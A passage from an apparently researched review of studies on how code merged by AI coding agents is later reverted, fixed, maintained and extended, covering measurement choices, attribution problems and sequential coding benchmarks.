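A stricter method gives a much lower rate. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) counted a Linux kernel patch as reverted only if a later commit message cited its unique identifier, and found that developers reverted 2.81% of manually written patches. Linux maintainers check patches carefully before accepting them, so their rate should be lower than average. Loose matching probably also explains part of the gap between 2.81% and 11.5%.

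The agents and humans in the table also worked on different sets of projects. The human PRs came from 810 projects, which supplied 9,750 of the agent PRs that Kraishan collected. The table includes 23,248 agent PRs, so at least 58% of them come from projects with no human PRs in the comparison. Codex's rate could be low partly because its projects were less active.

A genuine revert isn't proof of a defect either. A team may undo a sound change because a release is due or because another change has to go in first. *ReDef* (2025), a collection of faulty code changes from 22 C and C++ projects, started from reverted commits and discarded about half of them, mostly because nobody had recorded a clear reason for the revert. Reverts also made up only about 13% of the fix-related commits in those projects, so a study that counts only reverts will miss most repairs.

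### Checking that a fix repairs the earlier change

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tried to determine whether each later fix repaired the original change. They used Li, Zhang and Hassan's AIDev collection of agent PRs, keeping only projects with at least 500 stars. For each merged PR, they looked for a later PR in the same project that was merged within 30 days, had a "fix" label and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change in nearly every PR, such as changelogs.

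Two of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs and decided whether the second PR fixed a problem the first had introduced. They agreed on 45. A language model classified the remaining 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers checked a sample of its classifications and found that 90% of the pairs it had labeled as fixes were real fixes, for both agent and human PRs.

Of 4,505 agent PRs with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a later fix to one of the same files, but the check found that only 4.5% had a fix that repaired the PR itself. So in about four out of five cases where a later change had a matching file and a "fix" label, it repaired something else. That is a good reason to distrust any repair rate based only on file names and commit messages, including Kraishan's revert rates.

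Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human PRs only from the period that both groups covered. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of agent PRs (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of human PRs (95 of 4,063). Comparing PRs only within the same project gave an odds ratio of 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

Both rates underestimate how many changes needed repair, because they leave out fixes after 30 days, fixes to other files and fixes inside PRs with another label. The researchers argue that the comparison still holds because they applied the same rules to both groups.

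The 1.62 ratio may be too high because a later fix counted only if it was also in the dataset, and AIDev contains only a sample of human PRs. If people mostly repair human code and agents mostly repair agent code, the dataset will miss more of the repairs to human code. Suppose agent code and human code each need 40 repairs. Agents make 30 of the repairs to agent code and people make the other 10, while people make all 40 repairs to human code. A dataset with every agent PR but only half of the human PRs would contain 35 repairs to agent code and 20 to human code, giving a ratio of 1.75 when the true ratio is 1. The size of this bias in the real data is unknown, but it could account for much of the 1.62.

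The study also suggests that the number of commits in an agent PR before its merge may be an early warning of later repair. Among agent PRs in the same project that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a verified fix. A team can count those commits on the day of the merge, provided that its agents don't combine them into one before submitting.

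### Who does the repairs?

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, studied whole files. They sampled 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people during the same period in 100 popular projects, then collected every later commit to those files up to the end of January 2026. Each file had at least six months of history.

People made 83% of the later commits to the agents' files. Agents made the other 17%, compared with 7% of the later commits to human files. Sawada and colleagues identified agents only by account name, so they counted a change as human if a developer asked an agent for it and committed it personally. The 83% figure therefore probably overstates the share of changes that people wrote, but it is a better measure of the share they took charge of.

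Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found nearly the opposite for verified fixes. The agent that wrote the faulty change also opened the PR that fixed it in 69.6% of cases, and people opened the fixing PR in 27.4%. The missing human PRs would inflate the agents' share here too. Xia and Miller's results fall in between, since agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. The three studies count different things, and most commits to a file aren't fixes. The only finding common to all three is that people still do a substantial part of the work.

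Sawada and colleagues also found that agent code was repaired less often. Agents' files received 181 commits labelled as bug fixes, while humans' files received 284. In the first month, agents' files had about half as many commits of any kind as humans' files, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. The most common reason for changing an agent's file was to add a feature.

These results are hard to reconcile with Xia and Miller's, but a file is a cruder unit than a line. A bug fix may repair something another person added after the agent created the file, and frequently edited files get more of these fixes. The sample also leaves out Codex, because its commits don't identify it. It includes only new files, so it misses agents' edits to existing code, which have to fit in with work the agents didn't write.

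### Sound code, or code that nobody reads?

A low modification rate can mean that code is sound or that nobody is looking at it. Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may avoid agents' files because they find them hard to understand, and that some of the files may never run in production. In either case, the files would get fewer fixes even if they had just as many defects.

The line with the parking fault would have looked as good as a correct one at 30 days in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, at 90 days in Kraishan's, and at 180 days in Xia and Miller's comparison of bug fixes.

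Whether code changes also depends heavily on which file it is in. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed lines in 215 projects and found that agent lines lasted longer than human lines in the same projects when every PR counted equally. They also tried to predict which files changed by agents would change again. Using only a file's size and recent history, a model could distinguish a file that later changed from one that didn't 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that used the words in the code. A line may therefore last because it is in a file that rarely changes.

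Rahman and colleagues accept that survival doesn't imply quality. But they found that people and agents changed agent code for much the same reasons as human code, and they saw no sign that its defects surfaced later. They stopped observing in December 2025, at least five months after each merge, so their result doesn't reflect defects that nobody had found by then.

Some evidence suggests that nobody is checking the agents' code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found feedback or corrections from a person in 59% of merged Copilot PRs and 23% of Devin's, but in almost none of Codex's. Codex also had by far the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data. People may have left Codex's code alone because it was good, or because they didn't examine it closely enough to find problems. Cursor doesn't fit the second explanation well, because its PRs also showed almost no human involvement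 but had an ordinary revert rate.

In Xia and Miller's more informative breakdown by type of change, fixes were more common in agent code than in human code, while formatting changes were about half as common. This counts against the simple explanations that people just ignore agent code or that agent code is just better, since either should have made fixes rarer too. The pattern would make sense if people return to agent code when it breaks but seldom to tidy it, or if agents format their code properly the first time but make more functional mistakes.

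To help separate these explanations, researchers could record how often each function runs in production and how often people edit the code around it, then compare agent and human functions with similar levels of both. If agent functions still needed fewer fixes, their low modification rate would be better evidence that they were sound. Private companies often have such records, but the public repositories behind these four studies do not.

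## Why do studies of merged agent code disagree?

Studies of merged agent code disagree partly because researchers measure the code differently, and for some agents the choice of method determines the result. Rahman and colleagues tested this by analysing the same 854,139 lines of code in many ways. 2,802 merged PRs had added these lines to 215 public projects between late December 2024 and July 2025.

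Rahman and colleagues had studied these lines before, in *Will It Survive?*, and concluded that agent code did not change sooner than human code in the same projects. When every PR counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, so an agent's line was 17% less likely than a human's to change at any given moment. When every line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex. Devin's ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to distinguish its code from human code.

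### Nine choices

The second study lists nine decisions that every team in this field has to make.

| Decision | Common options |
|---|---|
| How to follow a line | by its line number, or as the same line wherever it moves |
| Which files to include | all of them, or only those that people maintain by hand |
| What to count | lines, blocks of adjacent lines, files or whole PRs |
| What counts as a change | any edit, or only edits that alter the code's structure |
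| How to label the reason for a change | keywords, a language model or a person |
| What to compare | code from all projects together, or only code from the same project |
| How to calculate uncertainty | as if lines were independent, or allowing for lines that change together |
| How long to follow the code | anything from three days to about a year |
| How to identify who made a change | by account name, or by co-author signatures as well |

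Rahman and colleagues combined the options for following, selecting, counting and comparing lines into 44 analyses and ran each on two groups of agents, for a total of 88. Devin was in its own group because developers hand it whole tasks. The other group, which the researchers call human-supervised, contained Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. They sorted the estimates by size to produce a specification curve, which shows how often each conclusion appears across the analyses. They then varied the uncertainty calculation and the follow-up period, and separately studied why the code changed and who changed it.

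Some of these options are worse than others. If a developer adds a comment at the top of the parking app's billing file, every line below it gets a new number, and a tracker that relies on line numbers may record changes that never happened. One of the researchers checked 300 lines by hand and found that 36% of the changes reported by that tracker were real, compared with 99% for a tracker that follows each line as it moves. On the same sample of human-written lines, the line-number tracker reported that 64.5% had changed, while the other reported 29.0%. Part of the spread across the 88 analyses therefore comes from a method that researchers can rule out.

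The choice of files can also distort the comparison. Many projects store copies of other people's code, or files that a tool generates, and replace them wholesale. The first study identified 205,180 lines of this kind. Human PRs contained 96% of them, mostly in a single file. Including these lines lowered the hazard ratio for both groups of agents from about 0.9 to below 0.4, which makes agent code look far more durable than human code.

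### One pull request with 41.7% of the lines

One Devin PR added 36,537 lines to pdfme, a library for generating PDFs. Those lines are 41.7% of the Devin code in the study, and only 4.8% of them changed. Across all but Devin's five largest PRs, 37.5% of lines changed.

Suppose an agent opens one PR with 900 lines, 45 of which later change, and nine PRs with 10 lines each, 4 of which later change in each PR. Across all the PRs, 81 of 990 lines changed, or 8%. The average share of lines changed per PR is 36.5%. Both figures are correct, but a team deciding whether to merge the agent's next PR without reading it should care more about the per-PR average.

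| What counts once | Devin's hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Human-supervised agents' hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 (0.43 to 1.89) | 0.89 |
| Each PR | 1.19 (0.91 to 1.55) | 0.72 |
| Each block of adjacent lines | 1.56 (1.07 to 2.28) | 0.83 |

Devin's code appears to last slightly longer than human code by the first measure but clearly less time by the last. Removing just the pdfme PR raises the per-line ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. The ratios for the human-supervised agents stay below 1 because no single PR accounts for a dominant share of their code.

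When Rahman and colleagues kept only PRs with at least eight months of follow-up, Devin's per-line ratio rose to 1.70 because this requirement removed the pdfme PR and 141 others, which together held 61.7% of Devin's lines. Following the remaining PRs for only five months gave almost the same ratio, 1.72, so the increase doesn't show that Devin's problems surface late.

### Why a thousand changed lines can be one observation

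Suppose an agent adds 1,000 lines to one project and a person adds 1,000 lines to another. The first project then switches payment providers, and one commit rewrites all the agent's lines. None of the person's lines change. This result of 1,000 to 0 could well be a coincidence, because all the changes came from one decision that the other project could just as easily have made. It could hardly be a coincidence if the lines were independent.

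Clustering by project accounts for the way lines from the same project can change together. The confidence interval for Devin's per-line ratio of 0.90 is 0.88 to 0.91 if every line is treated as independent, but 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering. The clustered interval is nearly 50 times as wide on the log scale these models use. Because an interval narrows with the square root of the number of observations, the roughly 466,000 Devin and human lines in this comparison carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

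The table shows what this does to the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code from all the projects together.

| Lines allowed to change together | Devin's code changed later | No significant difference | Devin's code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Those in the same PR | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Those in the same project | 1 | 18 | 3 |

The researchers shuffled the agent and human labels among the PRs 500 times and repeated the analyses each time to see how many significant results chance alone would produce. About a third of the shuffles gave at least three "changed sooner" results for Devin, so the three in the last row are weak evidence of a real difference.

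This objection applies to Kraishan's comparison of agents, which pooled PRs from many projects. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data and found that no agent differed significantly from humans once the model accounted for the project. The objection doesn't apply to Xia and Miller's main hazard ratios, which already cluster by project.

### No detectable difference is not the same as no difference

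When Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code only with human code in the same project, none of the 22 analyses found a significant difference after accounting for clustering. Only 31 projects contained both, so the comparison is too imprecise to establish whether Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Per line, Devin's code changed at an estimated 1.06 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.41 to 2.08, so the true rate could be less than half the human rate or twice it.

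The researchers calculated that this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true ratio were below 0.32 or above 3.13. By the same calculation, if Devin's lines really did change 50% faster than human lines, the study would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. Showing that the two kinds of code change at about the same rate would require a narrow interval around 1, such as 0.9 to 1.1, and therefore many more projects.

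The evidence on human-supervised agents is stronger. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 13 of the 22 analyses across projects and 11 of the 22 within projects, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced counts that high. Of the 44 estimates, 42 were below 1, meaning the agents' code was less likely to change than human code. The only analysis in which their code changed significantly sooner counted blocks and used the unreliable line-number tracker. But the result depends heavily on Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all include 1.

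### Was the change a bug fix?

The 88 analyses count changes of every kind, so they can't show whether agent code needs more repair. That requires labelling the reason for each change. Rahman and colleagues labelled 5,303 commits using keyword rules and three language models, then compared the results with 618 commits that one of the researchers had labelled by hand.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The keyword rules scored 0.38 against the hand labels, while the language models, alone or combined, scored between 0.69 and 0.72. Two people who labelled the same 100 commits scored 0.68 against each other, so the models agreed with the hand labels about as well as a second person would.

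The keyword rules mostly err by overcounting bug fixes. One commit, titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. The rules counted it as a bug fix because of the word "fix", while two of the three models classified it as an improvement to existing code. In one version of the rules from the team's first study, the keyword "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", the label that agents use to sign their commits, so agent code seemed to receive far more preventive maintenance than human code.

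Labels like these can reverse the direction of a published finding. Xia and Miller reported that agent-written lines needed corrections at 1.49 times the rate of human-written lines. When Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own data, they got a ratio of 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from the language models. Neither of their ratios was statistically significant.

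The 0.68 figure is weak evidence against Xia and Miller, whose own classifier scored 0.94 against hand labels. The 1.37 estimate uses better labels, but its p-value of 0.14 implies a confidence interval from about 0.9 to 2.1. That range includes both the original estimate of 1.49 and 1, which would mean no effect, so the new analysis neither confirms nor refutes the original result.

Rahman and colleagues also used the hand labels to estimate how often the models mislabeled one reason as another, and corrected the totals. After the correction, bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed each kind of code, whether Devin, the human-supervised agents or people wrote it. The data therefore don't show that agent code needs more or fewer defect fixes. They don't show that it needs fixes at the same rate either, because code that changes twice as often will need twice as many fixes if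 the share is the same.

In the hand-labelled sample, bug fixes made up 28% of the changes to human-supervised agents' code and 21% of the changes to human code. The language models' labels showed a similar gap in those commits but none in the 4,155 that nobody had labelled by hand, so the gap is probably specific to that sample.

The answer to who maintains agent code is more consistent. People made 87.7% of the commits that changed it, and agents were not in the majority for any unit or follow-up period. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made most of the repairs to their own code, but they counted only verified fixes. An agent's early follow-up work may not be repair. Of 20 cases in which Devin changed its own code, 14 continued the original task or started the next one in a series.

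### Agent code without a label

Every comparison so far also assumes that researchers know which code came from an agent. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 PRs that their source data attributed to agents and found that people had written the substantive changes in 6.2% of them. They also examined 200 PRs attributed to humans, and an estimated 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description.

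The second figure is a minimum, because AI help often leaves no trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists several ways this happens. A developer may accept an AI tool's suggestions while typing, or have an agent write code locally and commit it under the developer's own name. Codex's command-line tool adds no trackable label by default, and squash merging, which combines a PR's commits into one, can erase existing labels. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can also replace Claude Code's signature with any text.

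Unlabelled agent code in the human group usually makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 15% of agent lines and 10% of human lines need a fix, a ratio of 1.5. If a fifth of the lines counted as human came from agents, the human group's measured rate would be 11% and the ratio about 1.36. If half of them did, the ratio would be 1.2. This assumes that unlabelled agent code needs fixes as often as labelled agent code, which may be wrong if developers edit it more before committing it.

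Rahman and colleagues tested how hidden agent code would affect their results by assuming that it made up as much as 8.9% of the lines labeled human. The ratios for both groups of agents stayed below 1. But their PRs date from July 2025 or earlier, and hidden agent code should be more common in newer data because more developers now use agents.

The way researchers search for agents also determines which agents they find. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code. Searching only for Claude Code's account would have found 3.3% of those commits. They also found that Codex opened more PRs than any other agent but was nearly absent from commit records, while Claude Code was common in commits and rare in PRs.

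Xia and Miller may disagree with Rahman and colleagues partly because the two teams identified agent code differently. Xia and Miller looked for agents' names in commits, while Rahman and colleagues started from the PRs in AIDev. Codex opened 814,522 of the 932,791 agent PRs in that collection, and Claude Code opened 5,137, so the two teams may have been studying different agents, which probably also did different kinds of work. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents identified through PRs mostly appeared to build features, while those identified through commits mostly appeared to do maintenance.

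Software can't yet reliably identify agent code by its style. Horikawa and colleagues hid the agents' signatures in a set of 7.8 million commits and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. Given one commit of each kind, the best detector scored the agent's higher 86% of the time. But agents had signed only about 6% of the commits, so at most a third of the commits a detector flagged had been signed by an agent. Some of the rest may have been unsigned agent work. The detectors relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the commit message, which in a typical project was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people.

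### A checklist for the next study

Rahman and colleagues offer ten recommendations for future studies. These are the ones most likely to change a study's conclusion:

- Leave out third-party and generated files. Report results per line and per PR, along with the share of lines that comes from the largest PRs.
- Compare agent and human code within the same project. State how many projects contain both and how small a difference the study could detect.
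- Cluster by project when calculating uncertainty.
- State which PRs the follow-up period excludes, and repeat the analysis with a longer period.
- Check the labels for bug fixes against labels made by people, and repeat the analysis with a second classifier.

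## Is agent code harder to build on?

Agents complete slightly fewer tasks when they build on agent-written code than on human-written code. In two experiments that compared the two kinds of code directly, the average gap was between five and six percentage points. The more recent experiment traced the gap mainly to faults already in the earlier code, not to poor structure.

If people stop reading code and agents do all the maintenance, it may no longer matter whether people can follow it. Duplicated rules and 200-line functions would then be defects only if they also cause agents to make mistakes.

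*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) compared pairs of repositories that had the same architecture and behaviour but differed in static-analysis warnings and cognitive complexity. Across 660 trials, Claude Code passed no more often on the cleaner code, but it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and revisited files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which has a commercial interest in clean code, so the pass-rate result is more persuasive than the efficiency gains.

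Because the two versions in each pair behaved identically, this experiment couldn't show what happens when an agent builds on its own design decisions and mistakes. Most coding benchmarks can't show this either. SWE-bench, a widely used set of real GitHub issues, starts every task from code the project's developers wrote. A sequential test instead uses the code an agent submits for one task as the starting point for the next.

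### Extending the same program again and again

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote assumptions about Python into every function at the start will have to rewrite much of the tool.

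The agent sees a description of what the program should do, with some examples, but never the tests. It decides how to organize the code into files and functions. It starts each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so, like a new maintainer, it has only the code to work from.

A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. None of the 15 models strictly solved every checkpoint in a problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of checkpoints, but passed the core tests at 66.8% of checkpoints. Core tests cover only behaviour that the description states outright. The strict measure is harsh because an uncorrected mistake at one checkpoint makes every later checkpoint count as unsolved.

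Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of decline in the code. **Erosion** is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function gets a "mass", and erosion compares the masses:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the parking app consists of the fee-collecting function from earlier and two others.

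| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect fees | 5 | 10 | 15.8 |
| Print receipt | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Issue refund | 12 | 36 | 72 |

Only the refund function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72 ÷ 103.8, or 0.69. If an agent adds refunds for monthly passes directly to that function, raising its complexity to 20 and its length to 64 lines, erosion rises to 0.83. If the agent instead splits the original function into two with complexities of 7 and 6, erosion falls to zero. In a small program, one function crossing the threshold can change the score greatly.

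**Verbosity** is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines. A line that does both counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 20 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.30.

Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which a single shared function could have replaced.

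For comparison, the researchers sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 Python repositories written mostly by people.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

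Only 18 of the 473 human repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. The difference in how quickly verbosity grew is harder to interpret because the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step adds a major feature to a program that didn't exist a few hours earlier, while a human step runs from one sampled commit to the next in a project that may be ten years old. Most human projects also became more verbose over time, but more slowly.

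### Cleaner code from better instructions

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether instructions could prevent the decline. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and needless checks, and another told the agent to plan before coding. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompts raised costs by an average of 12.1%.

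The prompts mostly improved the code's initial quality. After that, quality generally declined about as fast as it did without them, although GPT-5.4's code improved over time when it was given the list of bad habits.

It is less clear that the decline causes failures. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018). It predicted the next checkpoint's cost somewhat better (0.167). The number of lines of code predicted both better than erosion did (−0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost). This fits Trivedi's finding that messy code makes an agent's work more expensive but doesn't make the agent fail more often.

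Pass rates fell towards the end of the problems. On tests of how programs handle errors, for example, they fell from 80.1% to 62.2%. But the later checkpoints may be harder, and a single run can't show how much of the drop is due to worse starting code.

### What newer models have improved

In November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard listed 34 runs, including several by newer models. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

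| Model and effort | Strictly solved | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.701 | 0.229 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.467 | 0.240 |

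GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate on the leaderboard, at 16.3%, but it solved 32 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. Each model was run only once, so the difference could be luck. Verbosity improved more clearly and is now half of GPT-5.5's and below the human average of 0.19. But erosion, at 0.559, is slightly worse than GPT-5.5's and well above the human average of 0.34. Newer models write less padding but still tend to add new logic to functions that are already complicated.

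With more effort, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both produced code with less erosion, but Opus 5.5 solved slightly fewer checkpoints. The lowest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.280 for GPT-5.4, matches the run in which Orlanski and colleagues gave that model the list of bad habits, so it doesn't reflect how the model codes by default.

The verbosity scores of older and newer models may not be fully comparable. Snorkel AI describes 205 patterns of wasteful code, while the paper has 137, but the older models' scores haven't changed, so the newer runs may have been scored against a different set of patterns. The leaderboard has no results yet for the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

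### The same task on human and agent code

To find out whether agent code itself makes the next task harder, researchers need to give an agent the same task on two versions of a program. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a framework called CodeThread that does this with existing benchmarks:

1. Take a real issue and the project's code from just before the developers resolved it.
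2. Delete the contents of certain functions, leaving their names and inputs.
3. Have an agent rewrite those functions from a description. Keep its version only if it passes all the existing tests and doesn't already resolve the issue.
4. Have the same agent resolve the issue twice, once starting from the developers' functions and once from the agent's. Judge both results with the same tests.

The experiment used four models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. It covers only the tasks that all four models could attempt.

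| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success rates fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by as much as 13.1 points. They rose in three and stayed the same in one. Several of these changes mean little individually because they come from only one or two tasks. FeatBench had 16 shared tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points comes from one task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points from two. The percentages for SWE-bench Multilingual imply 32 tasks, so every difference in that row also comes from one task. The results for SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks that span more files, are much more reliable.

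Across all the models and benchmarks, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 of roughly 2,500 pairs of attempts. It succeeded on the human code in 64.3% of these cases, or about 292, and on the agent code in the other 162 or so. Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so many of these cases would have occurred even if the two versions had been identical. But chance alone should split them about evenly between the versions. The surplus of 130 successes on human code means that the agent's success rate was about five percentage points lower on agent code.

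### Which differences mattered?

Patel and colleagues then used a regression to find what distinguished cases that favoured human code from those that favoured agent code. They had complete data for 405 of the 454 cases. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature was more common when only the attempt on human code succeeded.

| Feature | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Agent's functions check inputs or handle errors differently | 1.83 (1.15 to 2.92) |
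| Follow-up change adds more lines on agent code | 1.88 (1.02 to 3.46) |
| Other models find the task easier | 1.42 (1.12 to 1.78) |
| Agent's functions have higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61) |
| Agent's functions have higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 (0.67 to 1.48) |
| Agent's functions have more lines | 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61) |

Changes to input checks and error handling predicted failure on agent code, while the complexity and length of the agent's functions did not. For example, if human code won 60% of the discordant cases without such a change, an odds ratio of 1.83 would mean it won about 73% of those with one. The intervals for complexity and length are wide, however, so either could have a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect.

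In one example, the developers' function reports a failure to the code that called it. The agent's version searches the error message for certain words and, if it finds them, prints the error and continues. The agent's version passed every existing test, so the defect stayed latent until the follow-up task's tests ran, and no complexity score would detect it.

The regression explains only a small part of which attempt succeeded, though. Patel and colleagues used a language model to examine 262 cases in which the agent's functions differed from the developers' in more than style and only the attempt on agent code failed. The difference was still fully present after the follow-up change in 86% of these cases, but the model could trace the failure to it in only 20.6%. Most of the failures had another cause, which the researchers haven't identified.

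The design may also favour human code. All four benchmarks use public projects, so the models' training data may include the developers' functions and even the eventual fixes. And if the description in step 3 left out how a function should treat bad input, the agent had to guess, and its guess counted as a difference.

### Badly structured, or already wrong?

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined longer sequences of changes. The study used 100 series of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own.

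Pan and colleagues found that agents did worse on their own earlier work in all ten combinations of five coding systems and two models. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, their task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap grew to 14.0 points when the code also had to pass the tests for all the earlier changes.

Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points were already failing earlier tests. In one case, the agent had written code that split a program's input into lines incorrectly. It could make the next change to the developers' code but failed on its own code because it reused the faulty logic. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of their own code (interval −0.5 to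 +6.1).

Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave to later agents consists mainly of failing tests, not of code that is harder to maintain. This seems to conflict with CodeThread, which found a gap even though it used only agent code that passed the existing tests. But those tests can miss changes like the one to error handling, so some of the code in CodeThread probably contained faults too. Pan and colleagues' tasks were also small, which gave bad structure little chance to cause trouble. The typical project had 1,744 lines of Python, and the developer's change typically touched 17 lines in one file.

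The researchers recommend that agents check that all earlier tests still pass before finishing a change. This is good advice, but the agents in the experiment couldn't have followed it fully because the tests were hidden from them. In a real project, an agent can run whatever tests the team has saved, which would catch some of the inherited faults. It would still miss faults that no test covers, and nobody had written a test for the 25-hour day in the parking app.

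### When people extend the code

None of these experiments measured how hard people find agent code to extend. Patel and colleagues considered measuring this, but it would have required recruiting many developers. The closest evidence comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which reports a two-phase experiment with 151 people, nearly all professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI help, and 75 of them submitted a working result. The median time was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and its confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted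 code. The quality of the final code was about the same.

This counts against the idea that AI assistance makes code drastically harder for people to maintain, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase, but only 75 of the 225 assigned to it finished. That gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. If harder code made more people give up, the completion times of those who finished would not show that difficulty.

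The assistants also date from late 2024, and participants mostly used them to help write code, not to do the whole job. Every first-phase solution had to pass an acceptance test before anyone extended it. The result therefore resembles Pan and colleagues' finding that agent code caused no measurable trouble once it passed its tests. It provides little evidence about code that an agent wrote alone and nobody read.

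### Can a few hours of testing replace months of maintenance?

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that covers the longest stretch of real history. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start with an older version of a real Python project and try to make it pass the tests of a newer version, which is on average 233 days and 71 commits later. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. The published release now has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

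After each round, the score is the share of the missing tests that the code now passes, or a negative number if it passes fewer tests than it did at the start. The final score, EvoScore, averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Both average 0.6. If each round counts twice as much as the one before, the second agent's score rises to 0.77.

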